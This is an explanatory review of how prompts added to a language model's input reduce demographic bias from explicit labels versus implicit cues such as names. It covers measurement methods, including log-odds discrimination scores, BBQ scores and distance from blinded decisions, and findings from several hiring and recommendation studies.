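# How well prompts reduce explicit and implicit demographic bias in language models

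## What explicit and implicit bias mean, and what a debiasing prompt is

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help screen job applicants, suggest salaries and make other judgments about people. The models' answers can change with the person's race, gender, religion or age. A debiasing prompt is text that a user adds to a model's input to make the output depend less on these traits. It can be as simple as "do not discriminate". How well it works depends partly on how the input indicates the person's identity.

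An explicit cue states a person's group directly, while an implicit cue signals the group without naming it. For example, an employer might ask a model whether to make an offer to a 30-year-old accountant with glowing references and little experience. The file could call him "a Muslim man", which is an explicit cue. It could instead leave out his religion but give his name as Mohammed, or leave out both and mention that he prays five times a day. The name and the prayers are implicit cues. His qualifications are the same in all three versions. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested a model on a similar accountant in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. The three ways of conveying his religion come from *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), where a small model declined to answer a loaded question about "Muslim" or "Mohammed" but gave the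 stereotyped answer about the person who prays.

### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the model's weights (its billions of internal numbers) until these probabilities fit a very large body of human writing. In the process, the model learns which words tend to occur together, including stereotyped associations. Further training on people's preferences among outputs then makes openly offensive answers rarer.

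When an employer wants a yes or a no, a language model can give its decision in a single token. Tamkin and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished sentence and recorded the probability of "yes" as the next word. That probability depends on everything in the prompt, including the references, the name, and the instruction not to discriminate. Because the name is still in the prompt, the instruction can reduce bias only by changing how the rest of the text affects the answer.

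### Two meanings of "implicit"

Researchers use "implicit bias" in models to refer to either the cue or the response. Tamkin and colleagues use "implicit" for the cue, in a condition that replaces a stated race and gender with a name. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, use it for the response, and look for stereotyped word pairings in models that pass ordinary bias tests. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave ChatGPT a version of their task, asking it to divide fourteen words between Sara and John. ChatGPT gave Sara all seven words about home and family, and John all seven about work. This kind of link is an implicit association, and a model can show one even if it rejects the stereotype when asked about it directly.

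A bias can be implicit in one sense and explicit in the other. Some of Bai and colleagues' tests have the model pair pleasant and unpleasant words with "black" and "white", so the group is stated and only the association is implicit. When a hiring decision changes with the applicant's name, the cue to the group is implicit but the response is explicit. An instruction that fixes one of these biases may not affect the other.

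The response sense comes from psychology. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Lai, 2019) traces the word "implicit" to memory research in the 1980s, when experiments found effects of memories that did not show on direct tests. Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji applied the idea to attitudes and stereotypes in 1995. Its best-known instrument, the Implicit Association Test of 1998, has people sort words with two keys. In one round "male" and "career" share a key while "female" and "family" share the other, and in another round the pairings switch. Someone who sorts faster in the first round gets a score for associating men with careers. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026), people often show such associations while reporting egalitarian views, and test scores correlate only weakly with self-reported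 views. Psychologists still disagree about whether the test measures hidden personal prejudice or little more than which groups and traits a person has encountered together most often.

Researchers who study people also disagree about what "implicit bias" means. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) reserves the term for cases where people are unaware that a cue to someone's race or gender has changed how they behave. A score on the Implicit Association Test does not qualify, because most people who take the test notice themselves slowing down. This disagreement resembles the one in research on models, but much of that research uses "implicit" to describe how the text indicates a person's group, rather than whether the bias is conscious. Under the paper's definition, a recruiter who reads "Muslim" on a form can show implicit bias even though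 the cue is explicit, because the recruiter may not know that it affected their judgment.

Language models have no reaction times like those scored in human tests of implicit bias, and nobody has identified an unconscious in one. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) still defines implicit bias in human terms, as "subtle, unconscious, and automatic". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) argues that for models the distinction between implicit and explicit bias is only one of method, since the same weights produce the answers to direct and indirect questions. It offers some evidence from attitudes to Straattaal, a Dutch urban variety that people associate with migrants. Among human participants, results on the Implicit Association Test barely correlated with direct ratings of Straattaal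 (0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In models, word pairings and direct ratings correlated at 0.58, and at 0.73 when the prompt named the variety and the social groups. When people were given the models' pairing task, they followed the stereotype perfectly in 100 of 160 completed tests, which looks much more like a deliberate strategy than a reflex. The human and machine tasks differed in design, so the correlations are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that a model's polite answers hide a separate, prejudiced layer.

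### The audit experiment

The cue sense comes more from economics. In an audit experiment, researchers submit cases that are identical except for the cue and compare the outcomes. The classic example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), built on earlier tests by correspondence, mostly in Britain. The researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, each under a name such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington. Applicants with White-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15. A White-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names must account for the difference.

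Earlier audits had sent pairs of trained actors to real interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are truly alike, and that the actors knew the study's purpose. Paper résumés avoid both problems.

The method is even easier to use with language models. A researcher can submit the same file with one name, with another and with no name, which an employer would not tolerate. The version without any identity cue gives the model's blinded decision, which audits of human decision-makers can rarely observe.

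### Where studies draw the line

The cues in this research include:

- a stated label, such as "a Black woman" or "the Muslim";
- a name, such as Jalen Washington or Mohammed;
- a practice, such as fasting during Ramadan or celebrating Hanukkah;
- a feature of appearance, such as wrinkles;
- an affiliation or background, such as an Ivy League college or a family of priests;
- a dialect, which a prompt can name or merely show, as when a Dutch speaker calls money *doekoe*.

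Papers differ on whether names count as explicit or implicit cues. Tamkin and colleagues count them as implicit. The model they tested, Claude 2.0, favoured non-white people over white people, but less strongly when only a name indicated race. Vedula and colleagues group names with explicit labels, arguing that current models suppress stereotyped answers to both. However, their explicit condition mixes many labels with some names, so its average cannot show how models respond to names alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, draw the distinction differently. They first get a model's indirect answers, then measure explicit bias by having the model reflect on those answers.

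A finding that a prompt "reduces implicit bias" could concern a name, a prayer or a list of paired words, and results are comparable only between tests that use the same kind of cue. Even cues of the same kind differ in strength. When Tamkin and colleagues asked people to guess race from their names, the guesses were right every time for the White and Asian names but only 58% of the time for the Black ones. A small gap for Black applicants in that test may therefore reflect a weak cue as much as a fair model. Names also carry several signals at once, and those signals vary by place (Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French). They indicate almost nothing about age or income.

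Practices and affiliations have the opposite problem: they can convey too much. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership of minority groups because they felt that membership would convey more than race. Vedula and colleagues had people check 140 candidate cues and kept the 60 on which annotators largely agreed. One of the 60, "is homeless" as a cue for low social status, comes close to stating the group outright. None of the 60 is a cue for race. The evidence on names is therefore largely about race and gender, while Vedula and colleagues' evidence on practices and appearance leaves out race, so some of the apparent difference between types of cue may be a difference between groups.

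### Families of debiasing prompt

Most instructions researchers have tried fall into six types. The paraphrases below follow the wording in Tamkin and colleagues, except for the worked examples, which follow Vedula and colleagues.

| Family | What the user adds, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Plain fairness request | It is very important to me that race, gender and age do not influence this decision. |
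| Legal warning | Favouring or disfavouring any group here would have legal consequences for us. |
| Ignore this information | Our system had to show you the full profile, but take no account of protected characteristics. |
| Imagine you had not been told | Picture the profile with those characteristics removed, and decide as you would then. |
| Reason first | Think about how to answer without bias or stereotyping, and then answer. |
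| Worked examples | Here are some questions with their correct answers. Follow the same pattern. |

Actual prompts often mix the families. Tamkin and colleagues' "Ignore demographics" prompt also mentions the law and asks the model to imagine a redacted profile, so if it works, nobody can tell which part was responsible. The fairness request in Vedula and colleagues instructs the model to reply "Unknown" whenever the text does not settle the question. That is often the correct answer in their test, but an employer who needs a yes or a no cannot give the model that option.

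The term "reason first" is even looser. Tamkin and colleagues ask the model to reason about bias, whereas Vedula and colleagues ask it only to think step by step, without mentioning fairness. Many recent models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, because their developers designed them to.

Hills proposes a seventh kind of prompt, "could you be wrong?", which is asked after the model has answered. When asked this about Sara and John, ChatGPT replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Hills got similar replies on more than ten runs. These runs illustrate the prompt but don't measure its effect on bias, and a model that admits to a stereotype may still make the same decision.

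These prompts are appealing because they are easier to use than retraining, which takes data, money and access to the model's weights. Companies with closed models do not release the weights. Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt at almost no cost and reuse it with the next model. An employer who pays to use a model over the internet may have few other options besides removing a person's demographic details from the file.

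The usual measure of a debiasing prompt's success is the group gap, the average difference in outcome between two groups whose cases are otherwise identical. This measure is not enough on its own, because a model that answers "yes" to everyone has no group gap but is no use to an employer. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also checked how closely decisions made under each prompt matched the model's original ones. However, the model was given the person's identity when it made the original decisions, so they contain whatever bias the prompt should remove.

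The model's blinded decision is a better yardstick than the gap between groups. Suppose a model would accept 50 of 100 files if it saw no identities. It then judges the same files twice with a fairness instruction, once with every applicant labeled a woman and once with every applicant labeled a man. If it accepts 50 files each time, the gap between groups is zero. But those could be the 50 files it would have rejected blind, in which case every applicant gets the wrong answer by the blinded standard.

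## How bias and its reduction are measured

### Gaps in decisions and money

The group gap is the easiest measure to compute. Suppose a model judges 100 applications twice, once with every applicant labeled a man and once with every applicant labeled a woman, and accepts 62 of the men and 55 of the women. The group gap is 7 percentage points. If the model instead suggests salaries averaging $81,200 for the men and $80,000 for the women, the gap is $1,200, or 1.5% of the women's average.

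Hiring auditors often divide selection rates instead of subtracting them. New York City's rules for automated hiring tools call for an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here 55/62 or 0.89. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this ratio to language models. Ratios and gaps can rank models differently. A model that accepts 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of one percentage point, while a model that accepts 90% of men and 80% of women has a ratio closer to parity, 0.89, but a gap of ten points.

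Neither figure shows how many individual decisions depend on the cue. The 7-point gap could come from seven applicants whom the model accepts only as men, or from 30 whom it accepts only as men and 23 whom it accepts only as women. The flip rate, which is the share of applicants whose outcome changes with the cue, would be 7% in the first case and 53% in the second. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports flip rates alongside score differences for models tested on hiring, lending and medical triage.

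### The discrimination score

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will usually produce the same answer. Tamkin and colleagues therefore work with the probabilities. They start by setting aside every word except "yes" and "no":

p = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.72 and "no" has 0.24, p is 0.72/0.96, or 0.75. They then convert p to log-odds:

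log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

For 0.75 this is ln 3, or about 1.1. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds.

The discrimination score is the difference in the log-odds of "yes" between a person with a given trait and a reference person, here a 60-year-old white man. If the log-odds are 1.1 when a file describes a 60-year-old Black man and 0.6 when it describes the reference person, the score for that file is +0.5. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the average difference with a regression that lets the effect of each trait vary between kinds of decision, such as loans and visas. Subtracting the average log-odds directly gave very similar results. A score of +1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.72, which raises a probability of 50% to 73%.

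The score uses log-odds because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 100%. If a model accepts 95% of the reference group, another group's acceptance rate can be at most 5 points higher, so even a strong preference for that group looks small in percentage points. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A score of +1 represents an increase from 50% to 73% or from 95% to 98%, and both count as the same amount of bias.

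A bias with a large log-odds score can make almost no difference to applicants. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% is a shift of 2.3 in log-odds, but it changes fewer than one decision in a thousand. An employer also needs to know the gap in percentage points.

### The score for ambiguous contexts

Multiple-choice tests of bias need another score, because they let the model decline to judge. Vedula and colleagues built theirs on the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. Some of its questions have an ambiguous context: the text might mention a Muslim and a Christian out walking, then ask which one is the criminal. The correct reply is "unknown". If the model commits to one of the two people, the answer counts as stereotyped when it fits the stereotype about their groups. The score is:

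(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of committed answers − 1)

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and replies "unknown" to 70. Of the other 30 answers, 24 are stereotyped and 6 are counter-stereotyped, so the stereotyped share is 0.8. The score is 0.3 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.18, on a scale from −1 to +1. The same score can be calculated more quickly as (24 − 6) / 100.

Very different models can get the same score. A model that never replies "unknown" and gives 59 stereotyped answers and 41 opposite ones also scores 0.18, although it guesses about people more than three times as often. A score of 0 can mean that the model always declined to guess or that its stereotyped and opposite guesses were equal in number. Wang and colleagues note that in one case, Anthropic's Claude models scored 0 on BBQ because they were not answering the questions.

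BBQ also has questions whose text contains the answer, and a model that replies "unknown" to everything should score badly on them. However, Vedula and colleagues exclude "unknown" replies when they compute accuracy on these questions. Suppose a fairness instruction makes a model reply "unknown" to 60 of 100 such questions, and the model gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its accuracy would be 95%, even though it failed to use the evidence in most of the texts.

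### Distance from the blinded decision

None of these measures compares a model's decisions with the ones it would make without the identity cue. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, do this by taking the difference between the log-odds with the cue and the blinded log-odds, ignoring its sign, and averaging over all the cases. This distance can move in the opposite direction to the group gap. In the following invented case, the blinded log-odds are 0:

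| | Group A | Group B | Group gap | Distance from the blinded decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | +1 | 0 | 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| With instruction | +3 | +3 | 0 | (3 + 3)/2 = 3 |

In a hypothetical example, a model says yes with a probability of 50% when it can't see identities. When it can, the probability is 73% for group A and 50% for the other group. The debiasing instruction raises both to 95%, which closes the gap between the groups but moves both further from the original 50%. Christian and Mazor found this combination of smaller gaps and larger distances from the identity-blind answer in real models.

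How much the distance matters depends on the decision. If applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, raising everyone's score equally doesn't change their ranking. But if a bank uses the model to approve loans one at a time, the same increase will lead it to approve many people whom the model would have rejected without demographic information.

The cue cannot have affected the blinded decision, but that decision may still be a bad one. Like any added text, an instruction may also change the model's answers for reasons unrelated to identity. Researchers can check this by adding the same instruction to the blinded file. If the log-odds for that file also rise to +3, the instruction has made favorable decisions more likely for everyone. If they stay at 0, the instruction has changed how the model responds to the identities.

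Blinding is harder when the cue is implicit. The word "Muslim" is easy to delete, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, cites evidence that hobbies and mentions of languages can still introduce bias after names are removed.

### Four ways to misread the results

Opposite biases cancel out in an average. If a model favours women by 1 in log-odds for nursing jobs and men by 1 for construction jobs, its average discrimination score for gender is 0, but a woman who applies for a construction job still faces the full bias. Averaging the absolute values of the gaps gives 1, which is more informative.

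When a measure ignores the signs of differences, random variation no longer cancels out either. Models can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so groups will differ a little even when the demographic cue has no effect. Researchers can estimate this noise by repeating identical prompts, as *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) does in a study of résumés. But the comparison with group differences is easy to get wrong. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two identical runs. They got about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. On average, the range of six random draws is 2.25 times the difference between two, so noise alone could explain almost all of that ratio.

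Percentage reductions don't show how much bias remains. If a prompt lowers one model's bias score from 0.40 to 0.10 and another's from 0.06 to 0.03, the first model has the larger reduction (75% versus 50%), but the second ends up with less than a third as much bias. In Vedula and colleagues' test, few-shot prompting reduced implicit bias by 79% on average but still left a score of 0.23 for caste.

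A prompt also cannot reduce a bias that the model does not show without it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) found significant explicit bias in all 12 of its cases for GPT-3 but in none for GPT-4-turbo, where the average gap was 0. Implicit bias remained substantial in the newer models. A debiasing prompt tested on GPT-4-turbo could therefore show a reduction only in implicit bias. A low explicit score with the prompt would not be evidence that the prompt worked, because the model already scored low without it.

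A biased model can still produce a result that is not statistically significant. Suppose a model accepts 55 of 100 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −9 to +19 points, so the data fit both a fair model and a badly biased one. Knowledge at Wharton describes a hiring study by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. When the researchers changed only the names and pronouns on applications, they found small but persistent differences across 11 models, in favour of women and racial minorities. Morla and colleagues likewise found a small effect in hiring that their design could not have detected with half the data.

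A prompt can look effective merely because the gap between groups is statistically significant without it and not significant with it. Suppose the gap is 6 points without the prompt and 4 with it, each with a margin of error of 5. Only the first gap is significant, but the 2-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Researchers who want to show that a prompt reduces bias should test the change in the gap. To show that it has removed the bias, they should decide in advance how small a gap would be harmless, then check that the whole confidence interval for the remaining gap falls within that limit.

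### What names convey besides race and gender

An audit experiment shows that the cue changed the outcome. Whether race or gender was the reason depends on what else the cue conveys.

Names can signal social class as well as race, so a model that marks down Lakisha's résumé could be responding to race, to class or to both. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) collected more than 150,000 judgments of 1,000 names from people in the United States. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black names had less education and income than people with White or Asian names, and they placed Hispanic names lower still. Stating the person's degree did not eliminate the perceived class difference between Black and White names, although the difference was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

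Choosing names with a weaker class signal can weaken the racial signal too. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that names more commonly given by highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, are less likely to be seen as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Names also suggest an age, and Johfre (2020) notes in *What Age Is in a Name?* that earlier work on choosing names did not test this. Crabtree and Chykina (2018) show in *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* that how likely a surname is to indicate a particular race varies considerably with local demographics. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023), which has ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics, found wide variation even among names of the same race and gender. Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by adding "Gender: Female" or "Gender: Male" to the résumé, but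 this can test only an explicit cue.

### Checking that a cue works

Researchers validate names by asking people what they infer from them. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, had 4,026 people rate names drawn at random from a list of 600. For each name, respondents guessed the person's race, citizenship, income and education. They identified race correctly 85% of the time for names from their own group and 71% for names from other groups. Experimenters can use these ratings to pick names that most people associate with the intended race and that suggest similar incomes and education.

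When a model misreads the race a name is meant to signal, the measured gap can understate its bias. Suppose a model gives Black applicants a 10-point advantage over White ones whenever it recognises them as Black, but recognises only 58% of the Black names and takes the rest for White. The measured gap will be 5.8 points. An instruction that appears to leave a small gap when names signal race may therefore leave a larger one for the applicants whose race the model recognises.

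For practices and other characteristics, Vedula and colleagues asked annotators to write down the group that each sentence brought to mind, or to answer "neutral" or "don't know". They kept a cue if its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.60. For example, if annotators agree 84% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.60. They also removed questions that a cue could answer directly, such as who walks faster when the cue for old age is about walking. Finally, they replaced the cues with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen. The open-weight models then nearly always answered correctly, so the test format did not produce the stereotyped answers.

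Human raters cannot establish whether a model picks up the same signal they do. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a user's race. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black 99% of the time when the prompt said so, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list of names. Some of the difference between explicit and implicit cues in other experiments may therefore come from the strength of the signal.

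Combining demographic cues makes it easier for a model to identify the group, but harder to tell which cue caused a difference in its output. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, and the models they checked identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time. The male versions got higher salary estimates, but they also had words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

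The choice of cue can reverse a finding. Tonneau and colleagues tested names, dialect, past conversations and stated identities as cues on three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice, at least two cues for race gave clear gaps in opposite directions. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among six cues across seven models, but still enough variation to change conclusions about bias. Both groups warn against relying on a single cue.

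### The comparison the question requires

To find out whether prompts work better on explicit or implicit bias, a researcher has to test the same model on the same task under both kinds of cue, with and without the prompt. That makes four cells, shown here with invented group gaps in percentage points:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cue | 8 | 2 | 6 |
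| Implicit cue | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The prompt removes 5 points more of the explicit bias than of the implicit bias. Measuring this difference requires all the cells, because a reader who saw only the right-hand pair, 2 and 5, could not tell whether the prompt had helped with either cue. If the researcher added the blinded file, with and without the prompt, they could also compute the distance from the blinded decision.

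The design needs a lot of data. If each of the four gaps has an independent margin of error of 3 points, the difference between the two reductions has a margin of error of 6 points, so the 5-point advantage could be due to chance. Halving that margin requires four times as many files.

Few studies report results for both explicit and implicit cues, each with and without a prompt to reduce bias. Vedula and colleagues do, although their explicit cues include some names. Tamkin and colleagues tested both kinds of cue and many prompts, but they do not report how well the prompts worked for each kind separately. Christian and Mazor state each person's race and gender outright, so their results cover only explicit cues. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tests implicit cues with and without an instruction, and adds a blinded comparison in which names are removed. *Quantifying Gender Bias in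 Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to the full design. It tests one set of names that signal gender and another set with pronouns, each with and without a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion. Pronouns indicate gender more directly than names do, but they are not a stated label such as "a woman".

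## Yes-or-no decisions and recommendations from short descriptions

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of debiasing prompts in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They asked Anthropic models of up to 175 billion parameters whether a law professor should admit a student to a popular class. Each prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance-test score and grades, taken from a 1990s survey of American law students.

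Without any instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to say yes to a Black student than to an identical white one. When the professor asked for a fair decision and the model was told to write out how to avoid discrimination before answering, it was 7 points more likely to say yes to the Black student than to the white one. The prompt overcorrected, creating a larger bias in the opposite direction.

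The effect of the instruction also depended on how much training on human feedback the model had received. With only the request for fairness, the largest model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 steps of this training, treated the two groups equally at around 600 steps, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. Anyone using the instruction with another model would need to test it to know which of these results to expect.

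The same approach worked better on BBQ, the multiple-choice test in which "unknown" is often the right answer. A request to avoid stereotypes reduced the largest model's bias score in ambiguous contexts by about 43%, and the request and the reasoning step together reduced it by 84%. On BBQ, a model can follow the request by answering "unknown", which it couldn't do with the professor's question.

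### Seventy decisions

Tamkin and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extended the approach from one decision to 70, including loans, visas, job offers, scholarships and kidney transplants. A language model wrote a paragraph-long scenario for each, with "yes" meant to be the good outcome for the person. The researchers combined every scenario with nine ages (20 to 100, in steps of ten), three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts with explicit cues. In a parallel set, names replaced the stated race and gender, but age was still given as a number.

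When the prompts stated the person's identity, Claude 2 favoured women and non-binary people over men, and all the non-white groups over white people. It disfavoured people over 60. The preference for Black over white applicants appeared in almost every kind of decision the researchers plotted. When names signalled race instead, the racial preferences were much smaller, and the preference for Black applicants was no longer statistically significant. The age penalty remained, as expected, because both sets of prompts stated the age.

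Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 may have generalised too far from training meant to counteract racism and sexism, or that the people who rated its answers had unusual preferences. They did not test either explanation.

### Ten additions to the prompt

The researchers then tried ten debiasing prompts on Claude 2:

- three statements that it was "really" important for demographics not to influence the decision, with one, two or four uses of "really";
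- a statement that affirmative action should not affect the decision;
- a warning that the law forbids considering protected characteristics;
- a request to ignore demographics, which blamed a technical quirk for revealing them and asked the model to imagine a redacted profile;
- the legal warning and the request to ignore demographics together;
- a request to think out loud about avoiding bias and stereotypes;
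- a similar request that also warned against favouring historically disadvantaged groups;
- a plain request for an unbiased decision, as a comparison for the two thinking prompts.

The legal warning, the request to ignore demographics and the combination of the two were among the most effective prompts. Some others reduced discrimination more moderately. With either the legal warning or the request to ignore demographics, the average discrimination score was about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%. Claude 2's decisions also had a correlation of about 0.92 with those it made without the added text, so the prompts had not simply made it give everyone the same answer.

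In a memo for policymakers about the study by Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic presented simple prompting as a practical solution that could "nearly eliminate" discriminatory outputs. It also said that it neither endorsed nor permitted the use of its models for high-risk automated decisions.

The result is impressive, but the two summary figures could hide problems. The 0.15 is an average over seven traits, so the bias on any one of them could be larger. The correlation would not reveal a general shift in the answers. If an instruction raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the correlation with the original scores would be 1, even though many more people might now get a yes. Christian and Mazor later found such shifts when they gave similar instructions to two other models.

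Wording unrelated to fairness also affected the discrimination score. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in several styles, including an emotional plea, a list of pros and cons and a sloppy message full of typos. The bias stayed in the same direction, but was larger in the emotional version and smaller in a formal bulleted list. The score varied about as much between these styles as between the debiasing prompts, so some of the differences in the effects of fairness instructions could come from their tone or format.

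### Whether the instructions worked on names

Tamkin and colleagues don't say whether they tested the ten prompts on files with stated identities, files with names or both. This is the most important missing detail for an employer whose files contain names. They label their chart of individual decisions as using stated identities, but the charts of the debiasing prompts have no such label. The appendix that gives the prompts' wording doesn't make this clear either.

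The near-elimination of bias is therefore not evidence of how well the prompts reduce bias from implicit cues. Even if the researchers did include names, there was less racial bias for the prompts to remove, and no statistically significant bias for Black names even without the prompts.

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) reported results separately for the two kinds of cue. Working with the Dutch employment and social security agency, they adapted the 70 scenarios, translated them into Dutch and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in both languages. The people in the scenarios were 25, 45 or 65 years old, male or female, and from one of six backgrounds: Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican. Each combination appeared once with gender and background stated and four times with different names.

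Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans, and the preferences were usually stronger when the prompt stated the group. But in many scenarios the answer was almost certain whoever the person was. When prompts in Dutch stated the person's identity, GPT-4o's average chance of a "yes" was between 5% and 95% in only 10 of the 70 scenarios. In those ten, it was 19.5 percentage points more likely to say yes to African-Americans than to European-Americans, compared with 3.7 points across all 70. An average over many easy cases can therefore greatly understate the bias in close ones, where an applicant's identity is most likely to change the outcome.

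Huijzer and Chen wrote new instructions instead of reusing the legal warning or the request to ignore demographics. One set out rules of equality, one stressed the harm a wrong decision could do, and one told the model that it was an expert in unbiased judgment. A fourth combined the rules with the expert role, and a fifth added step-by-step guidance to that combination. (The text mentions four instructions for decisions, but the list and the total number of prompts both imply five.)

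The longest prompt, which included rules, a role and guidance, was the most consistent and reduced the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups by about 27% on average. In English, all five instructions reduced the gap for GPT-4o, but not all did for GPT-3.5.

Averaged over all instructions, the gap fell by about 15% when the prompt stated the person's group and by about 9% when it used names. This is some of the most direct evidence that prompts work better on explicit cues, but it is weak. Huijzer and Chen give no margin of error for the difference between the two reductions. GPT-4o also supplied the names, four for each combination of gender and background, so some of the gap between groups could come from how the model responds to particular names, which an instruction about demographics might not change.

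The 27% reduction is not directly comparable with the near-elimination of bias in Claude 2 because the two studies measured different things. Tamkin and colleagues averaged each group's advantage across scenarios, so opposite biases could cancel out. Huijzer and Chen prevented this by taking the gap between the highest and lowest groups in each scenario before averaging. The studies also used different models and instructions. Huijzer and Chen did not test the legal warning, so their results don't show whether it still works on newer models.

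Huijzer and Chen also had the models summarise the scenarios, removed demographic words from the summaries and asked for a decision based on what was left. If a model had described some groups more favourably than others, these decisions should have differed between groups. Only one of 64 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than the three or so expected by chance at the 5% threshold. Because the summaries showed little bias to reduce, they reported the effects of their instructions only for the models' direct decisions.

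### Recommendations for "her" and "a senior citizen"

Recommendation tasks provide better evidence for prompts when cues are implicit. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, gave three small open-weight models (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) a person's history of job applications or news reading and asked for five more job titles or news stories. The neutral prompt called the person "this user". Other versions used "her", "him" or "them", or a social role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". For each task, they paired 300 people's histories with every label, whatever the person's real age or gender.

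The researchers tested three debiasing prompts. In one, they told the model that it was an unbiased recommender that did not discriminate. In another, they asked it to reflect on possible biases and make sure its suggestions were fair to every group. In the third, they made the same request but named the trait to be fair about, such as gender.

Rotar and colleagues compared each list of recommendations with the neutral list that the same model gave for "this user" under the same instruction. One of their measures was overlap, the number of items on both lists divided by the total number of distinct items across the two. If the lists for "her" overlap with the neutral lists by 0.80 on average and the lists for "him" by 0.70, the gap between the groups is 0.10. The table shows these gaps, so lower numbers are better.

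| Task, trait and model | No instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on bias | Reflect, trait named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs, age: Gemma | 0.571 | 0.366 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Jobs, age: Llama | 0.504 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 0.191 |
| Jobs, age: Mistral | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Jobs, gender: Gemma | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Jobs, gender: Llama | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
| Jobs, gender: Mistral | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |
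| News, gender: Gemma | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| News, gender: Llama | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| News, gender: Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

The instructions clearly helped with age in job recommendations, where eight of the nine results improved. The largest improvement the researchers report, 74%, came when the prompt asked Llama to reflect on bias. (That figure uses the standard deviation across groups instead of the gap between the highest and lowest.) The same prompt roughly halved Llama's gender gap in news and reduced Gemma's by 40%. None of these prompts stated the person's age or gender as a label, so instructions can reduce bias from implicit cues too.

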